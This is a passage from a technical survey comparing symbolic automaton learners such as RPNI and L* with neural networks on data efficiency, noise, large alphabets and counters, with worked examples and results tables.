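The learner can use many such products to work out which states exist and how the letters connect them. For all but a small fraction of random automata, the data and running time it needs grow polynomially with the number of states, the string length and the required accuracy.

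The result is purely theoretical for now. Even in a simpler version of the algorithm, for automata with n states and strings of n letters, the bound on the size of the first batch of data grows roughly as n to the power 573,722. For ten states, the bound has more than half a million digits. The guarantee also covers only new strings of the same length as the training strings, whereas RPNI's automaton, if correct, works at every length.

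### Sudden and gradual improvement

These experiments suggest that a state-merging algorithm improves suddenly once its sample is characteristic or close to it, while a network improves gradually. RPNI, for example, scored 58.7, 63.4 and then 100 per cent on the longer SP8 strings, and EDSM's error on the 64-state Abbadingo problems also fell abruptly. The networks' averages on MLRegTest, by contrast, rose steadily.

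But an average over many languages cannot show whether learning on each language is gradual. RPNI's average on MLRegTest also rises steadily. For both RPNI and the networks, the average over 1,140 languages would look smooth even if accuracy on each language jumped from 50 to 100 per cent at a different sample size.

Individual networks can improve very suddenly, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks did when they had enough data and small enough initial weights. In a successful run, the error on new strings stayed the same at first while the training error fell, and then dropped at all lengths at once.

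RPNI's accuracy does not always jump either. On SL4, its accuracy on the longer strings was 81.3 per cent with 1,000 training strings, 97.8 per cent with 10,000 and 100 per cent with 100,000. On SL8 with 100,000 strings, its accuracy rounds to 100 per cent, but the automaton is not exactly right. An automaton with a few wrong transitions can still classify most random strings correctly, so exact identification may come suddenly after accuracy has risen for some time. More data can also make RPNI worse for a while, as it did on the kitchen timer in the previous section.

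Some of the suddenness may come from the search, because a single merge can change whether the automaton accepts a large share of all strings. *Phase Transitions within Grammatical Inference* reports no phase transition in the space of automata as a whole, but a severe "gap" in the part that standard merging algorithms search. RPNI partly overcomes this problem through the order in which it merges states, but it still tends to generalise too far.

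A clearer difference is that RPNI's threshold depends on whether the training set contains particular strings, while the threshold for van Rossem and Saxe's networks depends on the amount of data and the scale of the initial weights. Anyone who knows the target can work out the strings RPNI needs in advance, such as bbaabba and abbaabba for SP8.

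## Which ingredient saves data: queries, step labels, initial weights or pretraining

L*, RPNI and neural networks differ in whether they can make queries, which labels they see, where their search starts and what they assume about the target, so comparing them directly doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Some recent studies vary one of these factors and hold most of the others fixed, which gives a better idea of which ones reduce the data needed.

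### Choosing which states to label

Queries can save data even for a non-symbolic learner. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* for semiautomata, which are DFAs without accepting states. The learner must predict the state the machine reaches after T letters. During training it can ask which state the machine reaches from any start state after any string, and each answer counts as one label. Each answer gives more information than the answer to a membership query because it names the state.

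These questions make learning trivial for a very small machine. In the running example, the learner can complete the transition table with six questions, asking where each of the three states leads on a and on b. The method matters for machines with too many states to list, where the learner assumes that the transition function belongs to a known class. The theorems measure the size of this class by its Natarajan dimension D, a version of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible outputs. D is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

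A learner that does not choose which states to label could label all T states along each training string, or only the last one. On the hardest classes, both approaches need a number of labels proportional to D × T. Learning from last states alone is also computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions, for the reason Kearns and Valiant gave.

AutoLearn, the algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues, chooses its labels in three steps:

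1. It cuts a long string into equal blocks and asks for the state at each boundary. Each block is then a short problem with a known start and a known answer.
2. It trains a rough model on some of these blocks, trains further models with more weight on the blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. This technique is called boosting.
3. It chains the combined model, so that the predicted end of one block becomes the start of the next.

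Errors add up when blocks are chained. With 100 blocks, the model can be wrong on at most one block in 400 to keep the overall error below a quarter. Training a single model to that accuracy on random blocks would cancel the saving. With boosting, the number of models grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

Training the models on blocks of τ letters takes on the order of D × τ labels. Finding enough blocks that the current models get wrong takes on the order of D × T/τ more, because such blocks become rare. The total is smallest when τ is about √T. For strings of 10,000 letters, this gives blocks of 100 letters and about 200 × D labels instead of 10,000 × D, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

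AutoLearn then applies the same method inside each block until the blocks are single letters. With T = 65,536, for example, it divides the length by 16 four times. The number of labels is at most 2 to a power of order √(log T), up to further logarithmic factors in the exponent, multiplied by terms for D, the number of states and the required accuracy. This bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

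The practical benefit could be small, because the hidden factors are large. If the exponent were exactly √(log₂ T) × log₂ log₂ T, the bound would equal T when T is 65,536 letters and fall below T only for longer strings. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how many labels AutoLearn would use in practice.

AutoLearn needs training only on single transitions, and it can use any program that predicts at least three-quarters of them correctly, including a neural network. The network's prediction may depend only on the current state and letter, which excludes a transformer that attends to the whole string. Chaining transitions also requires the same transition rule to apply at every step. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed their sharing factor to detect this property in trained networks.

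The result comes closer to isolating the value of choosing labels than a comparison with L* does, because the class of transition functions stays the same. But the learner is told the names of the states, which L* has to discover. In one application, the targets are regular expressions with k letters, whose DFAs can have up to 2^(k+1) states. The number of labels grows only in proportion to k, but each label can carry up to k + 1 bits, while a membership query returns one bit.

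Counting labels can also understate the work required, since the state after 65,536 letters counts as one label, just like the state after one letter. Rajaraman and colleagues argue that for many machines a computer can find a distant state quickly by processing parts of the string in parallel. But someone testing a physical controller would have to run it for all 65,536 steps.

### Labels after every step

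In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) use fixed training data but richer labels. They train a network to control a reader that moves over a grid of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there and moves or stops. A trace records the symbol read, the symbol written and the move for every step of a hand-written program, but not the program's internal state. It is therefore the trace of a Mealy machine whose output at each step is the symbol to write and the move to make.

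Their main model is the differentiable finite-state transducer. It keeps a hidden vector h and has three matrices for each symbol x that it can read:

h(t) = A[x] h(t−1),  write scores = B[x] h(t−1),  move scores = C[x] h(t−1).

The controller takes the write and the move with the highest scores. As in the dense state-space model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, each symbol has its own matrix, so the symbol's effect can depend on the current state. In the running example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) stand for q0, q1 and q2. A[b] is then the identity matrix, and A[a] shifts the 1 to the next position, or from the last position to the first. In this way, a model with d numbers in its hidden vector can represent any d-state controller.

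Training starts with A[x] as the identity matrix for every symbol and with B and C at zero, so the initial weights contain no information about the target. The researchers tried nine training schedules per task. They counted a run as fully successful if it got every step right at the longest length tested, both on ten random pairs of numbers and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999 and 111.

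| Task | States in target | Training traces | Digits in training numbers | Digits in longest test | Fully successful schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | up to 5 | 1,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | up to 5 | 1,000 | 2 of 9 |

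The 25 traces for binary addition are a small share of the 196 possible pairs of numbers with up to three digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful decimal networks got every step right. By the theorem of Chung and colleagues, such a linear update cannot correct its errors on inputs that leave every state unchanged. So either the learned matrices must be very accurate, or the controller must rarely receive long runs of such inputs.

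A trace contains far more information than a sum with its answer. The number of steps for 5,000 digits fits the formula 2L² + 14L + 10, where L is the number of digits in each number. If the formula also holds for three digits, each trace has 70 steps, and the 25 traces contain fewer than 2,000 steps in total, each labelled with a write and a move. The saving in computation is less impressive. A typical successful run made 500,000 updates with 32 traces each, so it processed 16 million traces and used each of the 25 about 640,000 times. That would be 16 million samples by the method Fishell and colleagues use to count their network's data.

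The researchers also trained a simple recurrent network and a GRU on the two binary tasks, and both reached the same test lengths from 25 and 100 traces. On addition, the simple recurrent network passed the full test at the first check, after 100,000 updates, while the transducer passed after 400,000 and the GRU after 900,000. The special update is therefore not needed to learn from so few traces. As Papazov and colleagues acknowledge, these were single runs with different settings, sizes and random samples of traces, so they do not show which architecture needs the least data.

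They also do not show how much of the saving is due to the step labels, since no run trained the same network with only the final answers. The paper compares its results with those of the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary addition from about 200,000 sums with answers. The Neural GPU added random 2,000-bit numbers correctly but failed on some numbers of 20 bits or less with repeated digits. It also had a different architecture and training method. The results of Ebrahimi and colleagues are better evidence for step labels, because the same LSTM that failed to learn addition modulo 5 from final answers alone learned it from 80 examples with a label after every step.

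The traces also reveal the algorithm, because someone had already broken addition down into steps that an 11-state controller can carry out with the grid as its memory. The network only had to discover the states. Training a symbolic learner that merges states on the same traces would show how much data the network needs by comparison when both see a label at every step.

### What the traces leave undecided

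The training traces do not determine the target controller. Papazov and colleagues constructed an incorrect 14-state controller for binary addition that reproduces every possible trace with numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also found an incorrect 38-state controller for binary multiplication. The correct controllers have 11 and 32 states, so a learner that prefers fewer states would reject both incorrect ones.

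Gradient descent has no explicit preference of this kind, but it usually avoided such solutions too. The researchers tested a variant of the model that turns all weights into probabilities. They gave its hidden vector two or three times as many entries as the target has states, which is enough to represent the incorrect controllers. Five of the six larger configurations passed the full test on each of the two binary tasks. The researchers attribute this to an implicit bias of the training but do not explain its source. The same variant could not fit even very small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

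A characteristic sample for RPNI would settle the question, but a small one may not exist for these controllers. A controller's moves determine what it reads next, so nobody can give it arbitrary strings. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that, under this restriction, no algorithm can learn every such controller from polynomially many traces of polynomial length.

### A universal machine from 75 traces

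The most ambitious target is a 15-state controller that reads a Turing machine's description from the grid and simulates that machine on a given input. A transducer with 4,335 weights learned this controller from 75 traces, which covered five machines and inputs of at most five symbols. It made every step correctly in tests on those five machines and on five others not in the training data, with inputs or machine sizes of up to 500. The longest test had more than 15 million steps.

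No finite test can prove such a controller correct. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length for controllers that use an unbounded grid, although this is possible for DFAs. They therefore extracted automata from the trained networks. One method groups hidden vectors that lie close together, treats each group as a state and merges states until each symbol leads from a given state to only one next state. If this produces a contradiction, the program halves the distance that counts as close and starts again. For the variant with probabilities, further training pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the program then keeps only the most likely transition for each state and symbol.

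The paper proves that eight extracted controllers, covering all four arithmetic tasks and the universal machine, are equivalent to their targets on inputs of every length. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them, using programs to check the individual transitions. The controllers were extracted from networks trained by gradient descent, and they meet the same standard as L* and RPNI, exact identification. The guarantee extends to the networks themselves only if their hidden vectors stay close to the extracted states on all inputs, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

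### Writing an automaton into the initial weights

If an automaton for a similar task is already available, a network can be initialized from it. Fishell and colleagues prove that every Moore machine can be written exactly as a state-space model. They represent each state as a vector with a single 1, set the matrix A to the identity and use the matrix B to change the state. If the letter σ leads from state i to state j, the corresponding column of B has −1 in position i and +1 in position j. Adding this column to the current vector replaces state i with state j. The matrix C then gives the output for the new state.

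In the running example, the transition from q2 on a has the column (1, 0, −1). Adding it to (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 0), which is q0. For the same letter, the column is (−1, 1, 0) in q0 and (0, −1, 1) in q1. The right column therefore depends on the current state as well as the letter, so Fishell and colleagues feed both into the model as a vector with one position for each of the six combinations.

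The additive equation then no longer computes the next state by itself. If the state in the input is the model's own current vector, the update multiplies that vector by a matrix specific to each letter, which is the same update as in the differentiable finite-state transducer. The proof therefore does not cover the plain additive model.

To test whether such initial weights help, Fishell and colleagues took five families of arbiters with two to six clients and added a rule that no client may ever have received more than three grants above the average. Following this rule requires a running count of grants, which the original arbiter does not keep. They wrote the original arbiter into the model's initial weights, added small random numbers to the zero entries so that training could change the model more smoothly, and trained it on 9,000 traces that followed the new rule.

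Before any training, these models predicted 10 to 50 per cent of outputs correctly. They reached 90 per cent accuracy an average of 243 epochs earlier than models with random initial weights (p = 0.012). The difference was especially large for one arbiter with five clients, where the model that started from the automaton was almost perfect after 300 epochs, while the randomly initialised one had reached only 60 per cent after 950.

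Both kinds of model trained on the same number of traces, so saving 243 epochs reduced computation, by about 2.2 million repeated presentations of traces, but did not reduce the number of traces to collect. The higher final accuracy on some arbiters is better evidence of a saving in data, since it shows that the initial weights let a model learn more from the same traces. Training both kinds of model on smaller and smaller sets would measure that saving directly.

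Some of the gain may not be due to the automaton. The paper is unclear about whether the randomly initialised models also received the state as part of their input. If they did not, the comparison changes the input as well as the initial weights. Starting with the identity matrix may also help by itself, as it apparently did for the transducers of Papazov and colleagues, which contained no information about their targets. Starting from an unrelated automaton of the same size would be a useful control.

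The method also needs the original arbiter, and if L* learns it first, the queries L* makes should be counted. Memory is another limit, because B has a row for each state and a column for each combination of state and letter. With six clients there are 64 letters, one for each possible combination of requests, so an arbiter with 100 states would need 640,000 entries. On the round-robin arbiters with five and six clients, some runs exceeded the 10 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' graphics card.

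### Learning the initial weights from other languages

Initial weights can also come from training on many other languages. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with a Bayesian learner, which scores each hypothesis by its prior probability and its fit to the data. The prior favours languages with short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from such a prior and used them to find good initial weights for an LSTM.

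The method is called meta-learning. In each round, the program copies the LSTM, trains the copy on strings from one language and tests it on other strings from the same language. It then adjusts the original's initial weights so that a new copy would do better after the same training. Unlike ordinary pretraining, which adjusts weights to solve a task directly, meta-learning adjusts them so that the network adapts quickly.

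McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 formal languages held out of meta-learning, some regular and some not. A standard LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian learner. The two LSTMs shared an architecture and a procedure for learning each test language, so the difference comes from the initial weights alone. The meta-trained LSTM also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

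What those weights contain is less clear. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated the experiment with collections weighted towards complex languages and found that the meta-trained models could do as well. Meta-training on one language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism such as a counter. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the LSTM with a GRU, which cannot count in the same way. They conclude that meta-learning gives the network reusable mechanisms rather than a preference for simple languages.

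In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors…"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) question how well McCoy and Griffiths's network learned the languages. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each language for only 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 epochs, the loss on new strings rose as the training loss fell, most clearly on languages where few test strings also appeared in the training data. This happened with simple regular languages too. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting, because its prior penalizes complicated hypotheses throughout learning.

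The original score also considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which were in the training data. Well and colleagues used a stricter test on the language of strings with n a's followed by n b's. They checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right moment, for every n up to 1,000:

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Original score (1 is perfect) | Largest n with the end predicted correctly |
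|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

With more data, the original score became perfect, but the network did not learn to count any further. The Bayesian learner found the exact rule from 1,000 strings. Because this language is not regular, the test does not show how well the network would learn a finite automaton. It does show that the tenfold saving applies to common, mostly short strings and not to learning the rule itself.

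### Inferring an automaton from the prompt

A pretrained network can also learn a new language from examples in its input, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the RegBench benchmark for this, and researchers still use it to test new architectures, as in *ZeroS* (2026). Each problem contains 10 to 20 strings from one randomly generated automaton with 4 to 12 states. The network reads the strings letter by letter and has to predict a next letter that the automaton allows. The data includes no rejected strings, so it resembles ALERGIA's more than RPNI's.

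The researchers trained ten kinds of network on up to 40,000 such problems and tested them on automata that had not occurred in training. Transformers did much better than LSTMs, Mamba and the other architectures. This reverses the usual order in state tracking, probably because inferring a new automaton requires looking things up in several hundred letters of examples, which is easier for a transformer than for a recurrent network.

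Some of the transformers' attention heads, the parts that select which earlier positions to draw on, worked like an n-gram model, which predicts the next letter from the few letters before it. They located earlier occurrences of the last two letters and used the letter that came next. The transformers did not appear to reconstruct the automaton. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, a large transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from those of a model based on the last two letters, but 0.36 away from the true probabilities. They were 0.31 away from those of Baum–Welch, an algorithm for fitting an explicit probabilistic automaton to the strings.

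Looking up recent letters works well on RegBench because these letters often reveal the current state. Each state allows at most four letters, and the program that generates the automata never creates a transition from a state to itself. In the running example, the letter b always leaves the state unchanged, so the automaton could be in any of its three states after the letters bb. Good results on RegBench therefore do not show that a transformer could infer such an automaton from its prompt.

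Current language models were trained on far more varied data, including textbooks on automata. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks involving automata and formal languages. OpenAI's o3 was 33 per cent accurate on the regular-language tasks, but it is well behind the models of late 2026. Accuracy on such tasks also does not show how many examples a model needs to infer an unfamiliar automaton.

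A language model that can run code can instead pass the examples to a symbolic learner such as RPNI, or use L* if it can also run the target system. It then needs as much data about the target as the symbolic learner does. Pretraining enables the model to choose the algorithm, and the preference for small automata comes from the algorithm itself.

Pretraining can also reduce the feedback a model needs later. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a pretrained model that solves short blocks only some of the time, and a checker that tests whether a proposed state is correct. If the model solves a block of ten letters half the time, its chance of getting 100 blocks in a row right is about one in 10³⁰, so it would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from. A variant of AutoLearn trains on the blocks first and then chains them. The number of calls to the checker then depends on how often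 the model solves a block rather than how often it solves the whole string.

### Whether pretraining data belongs in the count

Leaving out pretraining data makes sense if the question is how many observations of a new target are needed. A transformer trained on RegBench sees about 15 strings from each new automaton, and pretraining doesn't change the work of collecting them. But the largest training set contained about 600,000 strings from other automata. If the transformer is used for only one new target, the total is about 600,015 strings, while over 600,000 targets pretraining adds about one string per target.

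Whether pretraining examples should count as data also depends on where they come from. McCoy and Griffiths generated all their training languages with a program, so meta-learning took computing time but no observations of any real system. The information came from the people who wrote the prior. RPNI and L* also contain an assumption that people supplied, that the target is a finite automaton, and nobody counts it as data. It would be inconsistent to count synthetic examples that convey a similar assumption to a network.

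The case is different if the pretraining data includes the target itself. The Tomita grammars and many textbook automata have been on the internet for years, and a language model may recognise one of them after a few strings. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) addresses this problem in a related task, constructing a DFA for a given regular language. It tests models separately on 90 publicly available problems and 180 new ones. A fair measurement of how many examples a language model needs would also have to use new automata, because the model's weights may already contain most of the relevant data about a familiar one.

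## Noise, large alphabets and unbounded memory

L* and RPNI need little data because they assume that every label is correct, the alphabet is small and a modest number of states is enough. Any of these assumptions can fail in real systems, and each failure affects the learners differently.

### One wrong label

RPNI assumes that every label is correct. Suppose the string b is mislabelled as rejected in the ten strings from which RPNI learned the divisible-by-3 automaton. RPNI can then no longer merge b with the start state, which accepts. It merges b with the state a instead, and nothing contradicts this because no other training string begins with b. The remaining decisions are the same as before. The resulting automaton has three states and agrees with all ten labels, but the letter b now moves it from q0 to q1, and it misclassifies about 40 per cent of long random strings.

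Suppose the data also includes ba, baa and baaa, all labelled correctly. Merging b with a would now put baa, which is rejected, in the same state as aaa, which is accepted, so RPNI keeps b as a fourth state. The mistake still spreads to other strings because aaa has merged with the start state, so the automaton rejects aaab as well as b.

A wrong answer does similar damage to L*. If the teacher in the earlier run wrongly says that aab belongs to the language, the row for aab becomes 1, 1 instead of 0, 1. No state of the target has this row, so L* creates a new state. If the teacher repeats the mistake whenever L* queries aab, L* is in effect learning a different language, the target plus the string aab. The smallest DFA for that language has seven states, the original three plus one for each of the four prefixes of aab. An error on a 20-letter string would add 21 states.

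Repeating a query helps only if the errors are independent. With a 1 per cent error rate, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied the harder case, in which a repeated query returns the same wrong answer. They ran Kearns and Vazirani's version of L*, with random tests in place of equivalence queries, on 50 random DFAs with 20 to 60 states.

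| Answers flipped | Strings the learned automaton gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

Learning removed most of the errors at a noise level of 0.1 per cent, but multiplied them by more than twelve at 1 per cent. The learner rarely stopped by itself, because each round used thousands of test strings and a wrong answer to one of them usually produced a counterexample. The researchers therefore stopped it after 250 rounds, when its automaton was on average about twice as large as the original. When the noise was low, returning an earlier hypothesis that nearly agreed with the last one made the automaton about a third smaller.

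### How much extra data noise requires

Random errors in the labels need not make learning much more expensive in data. The learner has to stop looking for a DFA that fits every label and look for the one that disagrees with the fewest. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others and with η below one half, the earlier counting bound becomes

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

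The reason is that a bad hypothesis can do as well as the target only if at least half the training strings on which the two differ are mislabelled. By a Chernoff bound, this has probability at most (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m, compared with (1 − ε)^m for correct labels. For ten-state DFAs over two letters, 1 per cent noise raises the number of strings required from about 5,600 to 7,000, and 10 per cent noise raises it to 14,000.

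Finding the small DFA with the fewest disagreements is at least as hard as finding a consistent one, which is NP-complete, so practical methods approximate it. ALERGIA's statistical test tolerates some disagreement by design, and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) sketches a merging algorithm for mislabelled data. The algorithm takes an estimate of the error rate and rejects a merge only if noise would be too unlikely to produce the resulting mix of labels. At an error rate of 1 per cent, noise would be expected to put about two "reject" labels among the 200 labels of an accepting state, but it would almost never put 20 there. The method needs many labels per state, so with only ten strings it couldn't identify b as the mislabelled one.

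### DeepDFA

Gradient descent offers another approximation. Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, train a network that is a DFA with soft transitions. For each letter x it has a matrix T[x], which contains the probability of moving from each state to every other. The network starts with all its probability on one state and updates

h(t) = h(t−1) T[x],

where h lists the probability of being in each state. The final h and an acceptance probability for each state give the probability that the network accepts the string.

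To turn this into an ordinary DFA, training has to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The network calculates them from adjustable scores divided by a temperature τ. If two next states have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent at τ = 1, but 99.995 and 0.005 per cent at τ = 0.1. Training starts at τ = 1 and multiplies τ by 0.999 after every epoch. It runs for at most 200 epochs, which lowers τ only to about 0.82, so most of the sharpening must come from the scores moving apart. Umili and Capobianco found that the soft and sharpened versions were already equally accurate when τ was around 0.8. The program then selects the most likely transitions and minimises the automaton.

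A wrong label adds to the network's loss, but it cannot rule out a transition that many other strings support. To measure the benefit, the researchers compared DeepDFA with DFA-Inductor, the SAT-based learner, and with automata extracted from LSTMs and GRUs using Weiss and colleagues' method, which runs L* on the trained network.

When the training labels were correct, DeepDFA and DFA-Inductor both found fully accurate automata of the right size for all seven Tomita languages. With 1 per cent of the labels flipped, DeepDFA still did so, but DFA-Inductor ran out of memory on five languages and returned automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3 on the other two. On the fifth Tomita language, DeepDFA tolerated up to 15 per cent wrong labels.

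The researchers also used random automata. The test strings were three times as long as the longest training strings.

| Target states | Letters | Training strings | DeepDFA, clean | DFA-Inductor, clean | Extraction, clean | DeepDFA, 1% noise | Extraction, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3,341 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 4,197 | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
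| 20 | 2 | 3,435 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 4,213 | 99.9% | 100% | 69.5% | 96.0% | 66.2% |
| 30 | 2 | 12,805 | 100% | out of memory | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 3 | 13,557 | 100% | out of memory | 61.7% | 98.7% | 60.4% |

DFA-Inductor ran out of memory on all the noisy sets. A set of 3,400 strings contains about 34 wrong labels, and an exact learner has to add states until its automaton reproduces all of them.

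The clean results for DeepDFA and for extraction are averages of the best five of ten runs, while the noisy results average all ten, so noise may account for only part of the drop. With three letters and noisy labels, DeepDFA's automata also averaged 37 states on the ten-state targets. The researchers did not test RPNI, EDSM or any merging algorithm that tolerates noise. The comparison therefore shows the harm done by requiring an exact fit, but not how a symbolic learner without that requirement would have done.

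DeepDFA works best when it is allowed many more states than the target needs. For one 20-state target, it did best with a limit of at least 70 states, and it still returned close to 20. Its bias toward small automata must therefore come from training.

DeepDFA can also handle uncertain letters. If a sensor reports the letter a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, the network averages T[a] and T[b] with those weights. DFA-Inductor needs definite letters, so the researchers rounded its inputs. Its accuracy fell faster than DeepDFA's as the noise increased.

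### Alphabets with thousands of letters

The bound for L* with binary search, (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m membership queries, grows in proportion to the number of letters k. For ten states and counterexamples of up to 100 letters, it gives:

| Alphabet | Letters | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 370 |
| Combinations of ten on-off signals | 1,024 | 102,600 |
| Unicode characters | 1,114,112 | 111 million |

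Better bookkeeping cannot remove this growth, because a letter that the learner has never tried in a given state could lead to any state. The learner therefore has to test every transition, and even one query per transition would mean 11 million queries for Unicode. RPNI has the same problem, since its characteristic sample has to cover every useful transition.

A learner can handle a large alphabet by assuming that many letters behave alike. In a symbolic automaton, each transition carries a predicate, a condition that covers a set of letters. Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers*, give the example of a search for a lowercase letter directly followed by an uppercase one. An ordinary DFA with three states would need over three million transitions for this search, while a symbolic automaton with three states needs six, with conditions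 such as "between 97 and 122", the codes for a to z.

*Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (Mens and Maler, 2015) adapted L* to such automata. The learner tries one letter from each interval and assumes that the rest of the interval behaves the same. A counterexample may then reveal a new state, as in ordinary L*, or only show that a boundary is in the wrong place. The number of queries no longer depends on the size of the alphabet, but the teacher must always return the smallest counterexample. According to *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2021), a 2017 algorithm removed this requirement by using binary search. Finding one boundary among all Unicode characters this way takes about 20 queries.

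Ordinary binary search can fail when the letters are rational numbers, such as temperatures. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 never reaches a boundary at exactly 1/3, because every midpoint has a denominator that is a power of two. Hagedorn and colleagues instead search the Stern–Brocot tree, which contains every fraction exactly once. Between neighbouring fractions a/b and c/d, the tree places (a + c)/(b + d), so the search from 0 goes through 1 and 1/2 to 1/3. When the path continues in one direction for a long time, the learner skips ahead in increasingly large steps.

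Learning the intervals takes a number of queries proportional to the bits needed to write down their boundaries. For a whole automaton, the bound is of order n³ log m membership queries and n³ equivalence queries, where n is the automaton's total size, including its predicates, and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Order also helps passive learners. Fisman and colleagues prove that symbolic automata over ordered alphabets are efficiently identifiable. By the definition in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026), this means that the characteristic samples are small and computable in polynomial time, and that the learner runs in polynomial time too. One of their examples reads whole numbers. It moves to its accepting state on any number below 100 and stays there until it reads a number of 200 or more. Seven labelled strings are enough to identify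 it, although the alphabet is infinite:

- accepted: 0; 0 0; 0 100
- rejected: the empty string; 100; 200; 0 200

The sample uses only the smallest number in each interval, and the learner infers the rest.

Combinations of on-off signals have no such natural order. Fisman and colleagues state that a learner may need 2^k − 1 queries for k signals, because a transition may require one particular combination and each negative answer rules out only one. This argument is sound for membership queries, but a learner that can propose the predicate "never" receives the combination as a counterexample, as with the combination lock. Angluin and Kharitonov gave stronger grounds for pessimism in 1995, when they proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn general logical formulas even with both kinds of query.

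Fisman and colleagues also show that characteristic samples for passive learners can be hard to compute. For each satisfiable formula, the sample would have to contain a combination of truth values that makes it true, so a program that computed such samples efficiently would also solve an NP-complete problem efficiently.

Fishell and colleagues' controllers have alphabets of this kind. Their network's learned input layer can treat similar combinations alike without having seen each one, which may be one reason the network did well on many of the benchmarks on which L* apparently timed out.

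### Counters and running averages

Some targets need more memory than any fixed number of states provides. For example, recognising the language of strings with as many a's as b's requires a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts. An automaton with 61 states can track differences from −30 to 30, which is enough for over 99 per cent of random 100-letter strings but almost no random 10,000-letter strings.

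A running average poses the same problem. If every reading is 0 or 1, the average is at least one half exactly when there are at least as many 1s as 0s. Even deciding whether the average reaches one half therefore requires an unlimited count. But the running count that Fishell and colleagues added to their arbiters stays bounded, because the new rule limits how far apart the clients' totals can be.

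RPNI returns an automaton even when no correct one exists. Given all 31 strings of up to four letters, labelled by whether they have as many a's as b's, it produces this one:

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | b | accept |
| a | aa | start | reject |
| b | start | bb | reject |
| aa | aa | a | reject |
| bb | b | aa | reject |

The automaton classifies every training string correctly, but it does not count beyond two surplus a's, so it accepts aaabb. The string bbb leads to the state for two surplus a's, because no training string was long enough to rule out that merge, so the automaton also accepts bbbbb. More data only moves such errors to longer strings. For even N, any DFA that is correct on all strings of up to N letters needs at least N + 1 states, so the automaton keeps growing with the data.

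L* also learns noise produced by a counter. Ye and colleagues built 160 devices, each of which accepted the strings of a random DFA and also any string for which a counter was at zero or below. On average, the learned automata were closer to these devices than to the original DFAs, and further from the original DFAs than the devices were. L* filtered out rare random errors but not the counter's changes, even when these affected fewer than one string in a thousand. The researchers conjecture that L* removes noise only if the noise has no structure to learn.

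The additive state-space model, which could not represent divisibility by 3, is well suited to counting. With A = 1 and an input of +1 for a and −1 for b, a single number holds the exact number of a's minus the number of b's for strings of any length. But training has to find these weights very precisely. If A is 0.99, each letter's contribution shrinks to 37 per cent after 100 steps. Trained networks often stop counting correctly at some point, as the meta-trained LSTM of McCoy and Griffiths did at around 50.

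### The cost of querying a real system

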